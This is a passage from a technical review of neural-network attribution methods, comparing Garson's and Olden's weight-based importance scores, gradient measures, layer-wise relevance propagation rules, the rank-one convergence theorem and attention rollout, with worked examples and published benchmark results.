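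Discarding signs can also assign importance to an input that has no effect. Suppose two hidden units without activation functions compute x1 + 2·x2 and x1 − 2·x2, and the output adds them. The result is 2·x1, so x2 has no effect. Olden's method correctly scores x1 as 2 and x2 as 0, but both versions of Garson's algorithm give x1 33% and x2 67%. Kingston, Maier and Lambert make the same objection in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*. They argue that opposite effects through two hidden units should reduce an input's importance, but in Garson's algorithm they increase it.

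### The same outputs from different weights

In the running network the opposite paths from x1 do not cancel in the output, because h1 and h2 are never on together. The weights alone cannot distinguish this case from the linear one. A second network makes the problem clearer:

g(x1, x2) = 2·relu(x1) − relu(x1 + 10) + 0.5·relu(x2 + 10) + 5

If both inputs are above −10, the second and third hidden units are always on. The function is then 2·relu(x1) − (x1 + 10) + 0.5·(x2 + 10) + 5. The constants cancel, and 2·relu(x1) − x1 equals |x1|, so the outputs are exactly those of |x1| + 0.5·x2. The scores are different:

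| Score | x1 and x2 in the first network | x1 and x2 in the rewritten network |
|---|---|---|
| Olden | 0 and 1.0 | 1 and 0.5 |
| Garson, output weight cancels | 50% and 50% | 67% and 33% |
| Garson, output weight kept | 67% and 33% | 86% and 14% |
| Size of the true slope | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 |

Olden's ranking reverses, and the new scores match the slopes for positive x1 only by coincidence. Adding another hidden unit, 3·relu(x1 − 100), would raise the score for x1 from 1 to 4 without changing any output for x1 below 100. Units like this can occur in practice. If a ReLU unit is off for every training case, its slope is zero, so its weights get no gradient from the training error and keep whatever values they had.

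The two networks differ when an input is below −10, and for a network with one ReLU layer this fully accounts for the difference in Olden's scores. Far enough out in almost any direction, the biases no longer matter, and each unit stays either on or off. Far out in the opposite direction, every unit is in the other state. Adding the slopes at these two extremes therefore counts each path exactly once, as Olden's sum does. In the first network, the slopes at the extremes are +1 and −1 for x1, which sum to 0, and 0.5 and 0.5 for x2, which sum to 1.0. In the rewritten network, all slopes are zero when both inputs are far below −10, so the sums equal the slopes at the opposite extreme, 1 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. Olden's score thus depends on how the network behaves at inputs arbitrarily far from the data.

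In deeper networks, a unit can be off for every possible input and still contribute to the product of the weights. For example, if the first layer contains relu(x1), which is never negative, a second-layer unit that computes relu(−relu(x1) − 1) always outputs zero.

No way of combining the weights can solve the problem if it leaves out the biases. For example, relu(x1 + 10) + 0.5·relu(x2 + 10) and relu(x1 − 10) + 0.5·relu(x2 + 10) have the same weights, so any score based only on the weights is the same for both. But when the inputs are between −10 and 10, x1 has a slope of 1 in the first network and no effect in the second. Including the biases would determine which inputs activate each unit, but how often those inputs occur depends on the data.

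Mak and Blanning identified the missing part in 1998. They point out that both Yoon's and Garson's measures leave out how fast each hidden unit's output changes with its z. Their own measure multiplies each path by this slope, averaged over the training data. For a network with one hidden layer and no activation function at the output, the result is the average over the data of the masked weight product, that is, the average gradient. (They also divide by the sum of the sizes over all inputs, which leaves the proportions unchanged.)

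If x1 and x2 are spread evenly around zero and stay above −10, each unit in the first network is on half the time. The scores before rescaling are 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for x1 and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for x2. In the rewritten network they are 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Both forms now get the same scores, and the score for x2 is right. The score for x1 is still 0 because positive and negative slopes cancel in the average. Averaging the sizes of the slopes would give 1 and 0.5 but lose their direction.

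### When the product is exact

A network without activation functions is a linear model, and Olden's scores are its coefficients, regardless of the biases or the data.

Olden's scores are still proportional to the true slopes under a slightly weaker condition, which is that all hidden units have the same slope. In a network with one hidden layer, the true slope for input i is the sum over hidden units h of w_ih × v_h × (slope of unit h), so a shared slope factors out of the sum. In a ReLU network, the units have the same slope wherever they are all on.

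Olden's scores also have the right signs and approximately the right proportions when the activation functions are S-shaped and each z stays near zero. The logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) has a slope of about ¼ there, so the scores are about four times the true slopes. The approximation fails as units move by different amounts towards the flat ends of the function, where it levels off at 0 and 1.

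### A published network with a saturated unit

Ding and colleagues trained a network to predict how fast a pair of enzymes removes a dye from water. Its inputs are the ratio of the two enzymes, the concentration of the dye (the substrate) and the concentration of what the dye turns into (the product). It has six hidden units, and it predicted the test data well, with an R² of 0.95. They report three sets of scores:

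| Input | Garson, output weight cancels | Garson, output weight kept | Olden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme ratio | 20.9% | 55.0% | 28.01 |
| Substrate | 52.3% | 37.8% | 10.16 |
| Product | 26.7% | 7.2% | −3.64 |

Changing the version of Garson's formula changes the most important input from the substrate to the enzyme ratio. Ding and colleagues prefer the version that keeps the output weight, and their abstract gives its 55% as the importance of the enzyme ratio. (Their printed formula for Olden's method has absolute values in it, but the scores in the table are the signed sums.)

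Olden's score for the substrate is positive, which should mean that more dye speeds up its removal. Ding and colleagues also applied Lek's method, which varies one input across its range while holding the others fixed, and found the opposite. At a given enzyme ratio, the predicted rate fell as the substrate increased, as it did in their experiments.

They published every weight and bias, so one can trace the error. The sixth hidden unit has an output weight of 12.85, while the other five have output weights of at most 0.70 in absolute value. The sixth unit adds 1.34 × 12.85 = 17.2 to the substrate's score, and the other five together subtract 7.1. But the sixth unit also has a bias of 5.02, and the scaled inputs run only from −1 to 1, so its z is 5.02 when all three inputs are at the middle of their ranges.

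The paper doesn't name the activation function, but MATLAB, the software used, defaults to tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. With tanh, the sixth unit's slope at the middle of the input range is about 0.0002, so the path that dominates the score transmits almost no change in the input there. The unit does respond where the enzyme ratio and the substrate are both low. Raising the substrate from its minimum to its maximum, with the other inputs in the middle, lowers the network's scaled output by about 0.75. With the logistic function, the output would also fall, but by less.

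### Tests on simulated data

Scores of input importance are hard to judge on real data because nobody knows the true importance of each input. Mak and Blanning built a network from the judgements of 36 business students about when to launch a new product. Garson's measure, Yoon's and their own all ranked the firm's market position first, but Garson's ranked the firm's financial strength second, while the other two ranked the cost of developing the market second. Three other kinds of model, including a logistic regression, ranked expected growth in demand first.

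Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, raised this objection to an earlier comparison of eight methods on ecological data. They repeated the comparison on simulated data with relations they had set themselves, and measured how similar each method's ranking of the inputs was to the true ranking. The connection-weight product had an average similarity of 0.92, while the other methods ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. Garson's algorithm did worst, though it was the most common method in the ecological literature. Only the connection-weight product consistently ranked all the inputs correctly.

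Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, reached the opposite conclusion. Garson's algorithm did better than Olden's product in every sample he simulated. He argued that most earlier comparisons shared methodological flaws, and he designed his simulation to avoid them.

One possible explanation for the conflict is the shape of the relations in the simulations. If they are linear, a network that learns them well may stay close to linear, in which case signed products are nearly right, while Garson's algorithm still counts paths that cancel each other out. If some inputs push the output up in one part of their range and down in another, signed products can cancel even though the effects do not, as happens for x1 in the running network, and Garson's algorithm has the advantage.

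The other is the treatment of signs. Suppose the true effects of three inputs are 3, 1 and −2. The third input ranks second by size but last by signed value. Garson's algorithm produces only sizes, so it could match the signed ranking only by chance.

In their abstract, Olden and colleagues describe "defined (and consequently known) numeric relationships" and a true ranking, but do not say whether the relationships were linear or whether the ranking took account of signs. Fischer mentions a nonlinear regression function in the abstract but does not specify the simulated relationships or define a true contribution. The explanation above is therefore a conjecture, and neither result is a good reason to prefer one method in general.

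Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) covered more kinds of relation in a third study, *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, by simulating linear, nonlinear and collinear data. They proposed randomising the inputs one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the network's predictive ability. This method ranked the inputs correctly on every dataset and performed at least as well as the connection-weight product. Kemp's group and Olden's group were each testing their own method, so independent replication would be useful in both cases. But randomising an input has the advantage of using the network's actual outputs, so cancelling weights and units that are always off cannot distort the result.

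Smaller checks have often used only linear data. *Variable importance in neural networks*, a post on the blog R is my friend, tests a version of Garson's algorithm that keeps the signs of the weights. The test used 10,000 simulated cases in which the output was a weighted sum of eight correlated inputs plus noise. The scores closely followed the true weights. The post suggests trying quadratic terms and interactions next, which would be a harder test.

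These simulations all compare importance scores with the relation that generated the data. A method can therefore do poorly even if it describes the network faithfully, because the network may have learned a different relation.

### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data usually end with different weights. If the two trained networks give nearly the same outputs, a faithful attribution should be nearly the same for both.

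Kingston and colleagues give an example in which it was not. They generated a time series in which each value depends linearly on the values one, four and nine steps earlier, plus noise. One network received only these three inputs and had no hidden units. Another received the previous 15 values and had two hidden units. Their Olden scores were:

| Steps back | True coefficient | 3 inputs, no hidden units | 15 inputs, 2 hidden units |
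|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| 9 | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| 12 | 0 | not included | 3.498 |
| 13 | 0 | not included | 3.530 |
| Root mean squared error | | 0.544 | 0.542 |

The second network had a slightly lower error, and the two networks' plotted outputs nearly overlapped. But the second network's largest scores by far were for two inputs that play no part in the true relation. Kingston and colleagues conclude that this network learned the wrong relation, and that one can detect this from its weights but not from its error.

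The scores themselves may instead be misleading. If the network's output rose by 3.5 for each unit increase in the value 12 steps back, it could hardly stay close to the output of a network that ignores that value. More likely, these weights lead mainly into a hidden unit whose output barely changes over most of the data, as in the dye network. Changing the value 12 steps back and measuring the output would show which explanation is right.

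Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes plotted the spread of Olden's and Garson's importance scores over ten training runs. Their network uses 55 ReLU units to forecast weekly radon levels in an underground laboratory in Spain from the previous 12 weeks. Both methods gave the most recent week the highest importance, but Olden's scores fell more steeply for earlier weeks.

They argue that such scores are useful only if the weights are as close as possible to the optimal set. But a network can have many equally good sets of weights, as the rewritten network shows. Their network has 771 weights and biases and was trained on fewer than 280 weeks of data, so the data cannot be expected to determine a single set. Averaging the scores over several runs reduces random variation, but not any error the runs share.

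R Documentation advises users to compare Olden's scores only within one model, and only by sign and relative size. This is sensible, but comparing x1 with x2 in the running example fails even within one model.

### The randomisation test

Olden and Jackson proposed a significance test for connection weights in 2002. Kingston and colleagues used a variant of it:

1. Train a network on the real data and record each input's Olden score.
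2. Shuffle the target values among the cases, so that no real relation to the inputs remains.
3. Train a new network on the shuffled data and record the scores again.
4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times.
5. Keep an input if its real score exceeds 95% of its scores from the shuffled data.

They applied a similar rule to the hidden units, using Garson's algorithm to measure each unit's importance, then removed whatever failed and started again. (The rule for inputs, taken literally, would reject every input with a strong negative effect. Two of the inputs they kept have negative scores, so they presumably compared sizes.)

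Starting with 15 inputs and five hidden units, the procedure found the three correct inputs and removed all the hidden units. It took seven rounds with backpropagation, the standard training method, and four with a global search algorithm. The network with two hidden units in the table above came from the first round of the global search. It still had all 12 irrelevant inputs, so a single pass of the test is not enough.

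The true relation here was linear, which suits Olden's score best. The test detects only inputs with unusually large scores. If a network learned |x1| + 0.5·x2 in its first form, x1 would score 0 and the test would discard it, even on data where x1 accounts for most of the variance in the output.

The shuffled data also simulate a case in which no input matters. An input that scores higher than it would on shuffled data may therefore still add nothing once the network has the other inputs.

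### Input scaling

Olden's scores, like slopes and regression coefficients, depend on the units of the inputs, so users usually put the inputs on a common scale before training. The choice of scale still affects the ranking.

Ding and colleagues rescaled each input so that its lowest value became −1 and its highest became 1. With this scaling, a single extreme case that made an input's range ten times wider would also make its score ten times larger, even if the function stayed the same. Dividing by the standard deviation instead is less sensitive to one extreme case, and it bases the score on a typical variation in the input.

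Rescaling an input affects Garson's scores only through hidden units that receive more than one input. The running network has no such units, so its scores do not depend on the units of x2. For the same reason, the scores fail to reflect the change when x2's weights shrink to 0.001, so this invariance is not a clear advantage.

### The case for small, nearly linear networks

Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke make the best case for Olden's product in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* (2020). They work in metabolomics, the study of the small molecules in biological samples. The usual model there is partial least squares, a linear method that condenses many correlated inputs into a few weighted sums and predicts the outcome from those. A network with one hidden layer and no activation functions has the same structure, and its connection-weight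 products are its regression coefficients. Mendez and colleagues proposed using the same products when the units are logistic.

They tested this on urine samples from 43 patients with gastric cancer and 40 healthy people, using 52 metabolites as inputs, which they log-transformed and scaled to equal variance. Their network had only two hidden units. They retrained it on 100 random resamples of the data to obtain confidence intervals, and counted a metabolite as significant if its 95% interval excluded zero.

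Olden's scores correlated at 0.85 with the coefficients of the linear model. The linear model had 23 significant metabolites and the network had 25, and 17 metabolites were significant in both. Garson's scores correlated at 0.75 with a comparable measure from partial least squares. Mendez and colleagues recommend Olden's product over Garson's algorithm, partly because no statistically justified threshold exists for a Garson score.

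The resampling improves on reporting the scores of one trained network because it shows which scores change from run to run, but it does not detect errors that recur in every run, such as those caused by two opposite paths that always cancel.

Mendez and colleagues take the agreement with the linear model as evidence that the scores are valid. It is good evidence if the network is close to linear. The test results are consistent with that, since the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier separates two groups, was 0.90 for the network and 0.89 for the linear model. But if the network is close to linear, the linear model's own coefficients would be almost as useful. Mendez and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be the better choice only for highly nonlinear relations, and the product of weights is least reliable for those relations. Comparing Olden's scores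 with the network's average slopes would test the scores more directly and take little extra work.

### Current use

Free software has helped keep both methods in use. The R package NeuralNetTools computes each in one line of code. Its page on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, notes that Garson's algorithm works only for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and doesn't show the direction of an input's effect.

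Desterke, Bennaceur-Griscelli and Turhan (2025), in *Regulation of Tetraspanin CD63 in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia (CML)*, used this package to study a blood cancer. They trained a network on the activity of five genes in single cells from patients in the early, chronic phase of the disease, to predict whether each cell came from a patient who responded well or poorly to treatment. Garson's algorithm ranked CD63 highest, and the paper concludes that the gene is associated with a poor prognosis and could be a target for new treatments.

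Desterke and colleagues based that conclusion on more than Garson's algorithm. They also compared gene activity between phases of the disease, traced how it changed along a reconstructed sequence of cell states, and examined the network with Lek's method and with LIME on 25 random cells. These checks are necessary because the Garson score alone falls well short of supporting the conclusion. The cells came from 16 patients, only five of whom responded poorly, so a gene that happened to differ in a few patients could rank highly. The score also has no direction, so reversing the sign of every output weight would turn predictions of a poor response into predictions of a good one without changing CD63's percentage.

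## Passing relevance or attention back through the layers

Relevance propagation also works through the network layer by layer, but it uses the units' outputs as well as the weights. It starts from the output score and divides each unit's score among the units below until it reaches the inputs. Bach and colleagues introduced the method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in 2015 for image classifiers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) lists later extensions to recurrent networks, transformers and state space models.

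### The basic rule

Let a_i be the output of unit i (or the value of input i), w_ij the weight from i to unit j in the next layer, and R_j the relevance of unit j. The basic rule is

R_i = the sum, over all units j in the next layer, of (a_i·w_ij / z_j) × R_j

where z_j, as before, is everything that enters unit j, including its bias. The shares for one layer form a matrix, and the scores for the inputs are the product of these matrices, one per layer, applied to the output score. Unlike the weight matrices in Olden's product, these matrices change with the input.

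In the running example, the network |x1| + 0.5·x2 outputs 2.5 at (2, 1). Unit h1 outputs 2 and has an output weight of 1, so its share of the output is 2. Unit h3 outputs 1 and has an output weight of 0.5, so its share is 0.5. Units h2 and h4 are off and get no share. Each unit has only one input, which receives that unit's whole share, so x1 scores 2 and x2 scores 0.5.

These relevance scores equal gradient times input, as they always do in ReLU networks. Suppose R_j is the unit's output a_j times the slope of the network's score with respect to a_j. If the unit is on, a_j equals z_j, so dividing R_j by z_j leaves only the slope. If the unit is off, R_j is zero. R_i is therefore a_i times the sum, over the units that are on, of each weight times the slope above it, which equals a_i times the slope with respect to a_i. The same argument applies at every layer. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020),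 in *When Explanations Lie*, give the conditions for this equality as linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, which passes on the largest value in a patch.

The basic rule therefore shares the weaknesses of gradient times input. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, give the example of the unit relu(0.9·x1 − x2), where x1 stands for chest pain, x2 for pain that worsens with breathing, and the output for heart attack risk. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0, so there is no relevance to share and both inputs score 0, even though the output would be 0.9 without x2. In fully connected networks, they found that on average 49% of units were involved in conflicts that gradient-based methods miss.

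Biases cause the same shortfall as before, unless one leaves them out of the denominator. In the altered network |x1 − 1| + 0.5·x2 at (2, 1), leaving them out lowers the score for x1 from 2 to 1, so the inputs' scores add up to the output, 1.5. But x1's contribution relative to zero is 0, so the new score is still wrong by that measure.

Shares can also become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs send 5 and −4.9 into a unit, z is 0.1 and the shares are 50 and −49 times the unit's relevance. The ε-rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as z. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to 25 and −24.5 times the unit's relevance, but they add up to only half of it.

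### Separating positive and negative contributions

The z⁺-rule is a more drastic remedy. It sets negative contributions a_i·w_ij to zero and divides each contribution by the sum of the positive ones, so all shares lie between 0 and 1. Sixt and colleagues note that Deep Taylor Decomposition (for layers that follow a ReLU) and Excitation Backpropagation use the same rule.

The αβ-rule computes the positive and negative shares separately. It multiplies the positive shares by α and subtracts β times the negative shares, with α − β = 1, so that the total stays the same. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺-rule.

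At (2, −1) the running network's output is 1.5, to which h1 contributes 2 and h4 contributes −0.5. Changing the rule at the output unit, and using the basic rule below it, gives:

| Rule at the output unit | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| z⁺ | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

All three satisfy completeness, but only the basic rule gives the true contributions. The z⁺-rule hides the effect of x2 entirely. (The αβ-rule needs an exception for units whose contributions all have the same sign. With α = 2, a unit with only positive contributions would otherwise pass on twice its relevance.)

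On image classifiers, the z⁺-rule and the αβ-rule tend to produce cleaner maps than gradients do, and they became popular with practitioners. Sixt and colleagues cite studies that used such maps to classify whale sounds and to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

### The rank-one theorem

With the z⁺-rule, the map is a product of matrices without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of this kind loses nearly all the information from the later layers. Their theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices of bounded size, and it has three conditions:

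- The matrices approach a limit.
- No column of the limit is all zeros.
- No two columns of the limit are orthogonal, which for non-negative columns means that every pair has a positive entry in some common row.

The product then converges to a rank-one matrix, which sends every vector to a multiple of one fixed vector. Changing the relevance assigned at the top of the network therefore changes only the scale or sign of the resulting relevance map.

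Column j of each matrix lists the share of unit j's relevance that goes to each unit below. Multiplying by another matrix replaces the product's columns with weighted averages of the previous columns. These averages lie between the columns they combine, so the angles between columns shrink. The last condition excludes cases where two units draw on entirely separate inputs, because then there is nothing to average.

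Suppose every layer divides relevance according to the matrix [[0.7, 0.3], [0.3, 0.7]], and the top layer has one unit for "cat" and one for "dog". An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the second.

| Number of layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) |
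| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |
| 10 | (0.50005, 0.49995) | (0.49995, 0.50005) |

The difference between the two entries shrinks by a factor of 0.4 per layer. After five layers, the maps for opposite answers are almost the same.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 weight layers. The product of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications its columns pointed in the same direction to within rounding error.

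Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at each location of an image, slow this convergence. A filter that covers a single location never mixes relevance between locations, so the convergence happens only within each location. Overlapping filters mix relevance between locations, but more slowly than fully connected layers do. The theorem does not apply to the running network, which has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit has only one input, so the columns for h1 and h3 are orthogonal.

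### Tests on image classifiers

Sixt and colleagues tested these rules and several related methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 (a deeper classifier with connections that skip layers) and a small six-layer network, using 200 images for each result.

The first test compared the map for an image's correct class with the map for a random class. The similarity measure, SSIM, is 1 for identical images. It was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one photograph, the z⁺-rule produced nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

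Next, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The converging methods still gave maps similar to the originals after some of VGG-16's convolutional layers had been randomised. Because randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of the whole map, they compared the original map with both the new map and its inverted version, and kept the higher similarity.

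The third test measured the convergence directly. They passed two random relevance vectors down from a late layer and computed the cosine similarity between the results at each layer, with 1 meaning the same direction. Every method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99, including the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16, but the maps were noisy. Even on the six-layer network, the z⁺-rule's median similarity was within a millionth of 1.

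Negative shares therefore remove the theorem's guarantee of convergence, but convergence can still occur. DeepLIFT, which propagates finite differences from a baseline, avoids convergence because of how it handles signs. It keeps separate positive and negative scores, and a negative weight moves relevance from one to the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, each set of scores was propagated through its own chain of matrices, and DeepLIFT converged too.

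They suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because most images in the standard datasets show a single object, so users rarely compared the maps for two classes. The problem may also matter little in some applications. In their example of Alzheimer's disease, small local features may be enough for the prediction, and the scan contains no conflicting evidence. A map can then mark useful regions without showing how the later layers reach their decision.

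### The parameter-randomisation check

The test with random weights comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). They reasoned that a map that stays the same when the weights are randomised cannot explain what the network learned. They randomised the layers cumulatively from the top and, separately, one at a time. They also compared maps from a network trained on real labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

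Plain gradients changed, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way down, showed no change. (Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code that had kept its maps identical for early layers, but their own tests also found it insensitive to the later layers.)

For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, how much randomising the layers appeared to change the maps depended on the similarity measure. The bird from the original photograph was still visible after randomisation, and rank correlations between absolute scores stayed high. But correlations between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Multiplying by the input explains part of the remaining similarity, because a black background coded as 0 always scores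 0, so the outline of a handwritten digit survives.

Later work questioned how much the check reveals. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the check's results depend on the data. In its experiments, networks learned from images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to pick out that object. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how the random weights are drawn. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) criticised randomising from the top down. One reason for caution is that randomising only the top layers leaves the lower layers' activations unchanged, so even a correct map might keep some of its structure.

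Passing the check is also weak evidence. Olden's scores depend on every weight and would change under randomisation, yet they give x1 a score of 0 in the running example. The check is more useful for rejecting methods. Researchers still run it, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a new image classifier designed to be interpretable.

### Attention rollout

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Each layer has an attention step, which gives each position a weighted average of vectors, called values, computed from the positions it can draw on. A small fully connected network, the MLP, then processes each position separately. The attention weights for each position are positive and add up to 1, so they can look like measures of importance.

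Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, combines the weights of all layers by multiplying the attention matrices:

rollout up to layer l = attention matrix of layer l × rollout up to layer l − 1

Row s of the result is meant to show how much each input token matters to position s. Implementations usually average each attention matrix with the identity matrix first to account for the residual connections that add a layer's input to its output.

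Rollout's product of attention matrices leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs. Suppose a position gives 90% of its attention to a token with a value of 0 and 10% to a token with a value of 5. The result is 0.5, all of it from the second token, but the first token has nine times the attention weight. Rollout also does not use the output score, so its map is the same for every class and cannot show that a token lowered the score.

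The rank-one argument may also apply to products of attention matrices, but this is an inference from the theorem of Sixt and colleagues, who tested image classifiers built from convolutions. Attention matrices have no negative entries, and the transposed product has the form that the theorem covers. If the other conditions hold, all rows become equal in the limit, and every position gets the same map.

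In many language models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The first token therefore attends only to itself, so its row is always (1, 0, 0, …), and if all rows converge, they must converge to that one. For example, if there are two tokens and the second divides its attention equally between them in every layer, rollout assigns the first token 97% of the credit at the second position after five layers and 99.98% after 12. Averaging with the identity matrix slows convergence, but the first token still gets 97% after 12 layers. Real attention varies between layers, and positions that attend mostly to themselves converge more slowly, so the extent of convergence in a given model has to be measured.

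Jain and Wallace argued from experiments in 2019 that attention weights do not explain predictions, because they correlate poorly with other importance measures. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that this poor correlation did not rule out their usefulness. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) derived exact expressions for a transformer with a single attention layer and concluded that gradients and LIME provide more insight than attention weights. In one of their examples, a sentiment classifier's attention was highest on "popular", but no other method ranked that word highest. Only LIME and gradient times input showed that "questionable" counted against a positive rating.

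### Mixing rules by layer

One response to the convergence problem is to use the basic rule in the final, fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers, so that the final layers can affect the map. Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended this combination in 2019. When Sixt and colleagues tested it on VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the maps, but mainly in the brightness of whole regions. The convolutional layers still converged, so the later layers could not shift relevance from one detail to another within a region.

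The combination did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. This network averages over all locations before its last layer, so the same relevance vector is passed back to each location. Its later convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 locations, and a few overlapping filters are enough to mix relevance across the grid.

Contrastive methods subtract the map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. This makes the differences between classes visible, but Sixt and colleagues point out that the underlying rules still converge. In the two-unit example, subtracting the five-layer map for "dog" from the one for "cat" gives (0.01, −0.01). The signs are right, but the difference is only 1% of its original size.

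### Rules for transformers

Transformers contain operations that the basic rule does not cover. Attention multiplies the attention weights by the values, and both depend on the input. Softmax, which produces the attention weights, turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its size.

In 2019, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to score attention heads, the parallel units of an attention step, but did not continue down to the input tokens. Ali and colleagues proposed a simpler approach in 2022, now known as CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants and sends all relevance through the values. (Circuit tracing, the subject of the next section, holds the same quantities constant.)

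Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules that also send relevance through the attention weights:

- Linear layers use the ε-rule.
- An activation function passes its relevance to its single input unchanged.
- A product of two quantities gives half its relevance to each.
- Softmax gives input i the amount x_i × (R_i − s_i × the sum of all R_j), where x_i is the input and s_i and R_i are the output and its relevance.
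- Normalisation passes relevance through unchanged, as if the divisor were constant.

The softmax rule comes from a linear approximation and does not conserve relevance. If all inputs are 0, softmax still outputs equal positive weights, but the rule gives every input a score of 0. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the missing relevance to a hidden bias. For normalisation, the same approximation would lose more than 99% of the relevance, because making a vector longer barely changes its normalised version. They therefore treat the divisor as constant.

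The whole calculation still takes one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input times a gradient with altered slopes at the nonlinear steps. The ε-rule keeps negative shares, so the rank-one theorem does not imply that these maps converge. For image transformers, however, Achtibat and colleagues use the γ-rule, which increases the positive weights to reduce noise. As γ grows, this rule approaches the z⁺-rule, so a large γ might make the maps converge. This is also an inference, but it is worth testing because Achtibat and colleagues say tuning γ is crucial for accurate maps.

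The faithfulness evaluation replaced tokens or image patches with a baseline, once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order. The score is the area between the two output curves, and a higher score indicates greater faithfulness.

| Method | Image transformer (ViT-B-16), ImageNet | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
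| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On both language tasks, plain rollout did worse than random scores. AttnLRP ranked first in every column, but on images most of its lead over CP-LRP came from the γ-rule. When Achtibat and colleagues added the same rule to CP-LRP, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06.

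They also measured how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer to a reading question. For Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that routes each token to a few of its sub-networks, the rate was 96% with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. For Flan-T5-XL, which has no such routing, the rates were 94% and 91%, respectively. This test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since a model may also rely on words outside the answer.

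### Disagreement over the transformer rules

These were the developers' own tests, and a later comparison was less favourable. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show that AttnLRP's scores depend on the order in which a network multiplies things. For x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24:

| Order of multiplication | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
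| (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Drop when the input is set to 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The last input to join the product gets half the relevance, and the other two divide the rest. You et al. confirmed this on a small handwritten-digit classifier that uses attention without softmax, so the order of multiplication can change without changing the function. The AttnLRP scores for the two orders correlated at 0.79. Their correlations with leave-one-out scores, which measure the drop in the output after removing one input, were only 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated Gradients gave the same scores for both orders, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37.

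They then compared the methods on BERT, a 2018 language model, using full film reviews (IMDB) and sentences from film reviews (SST). The removal score is again the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Same, IMDB | Removal score, SST | Same, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
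| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

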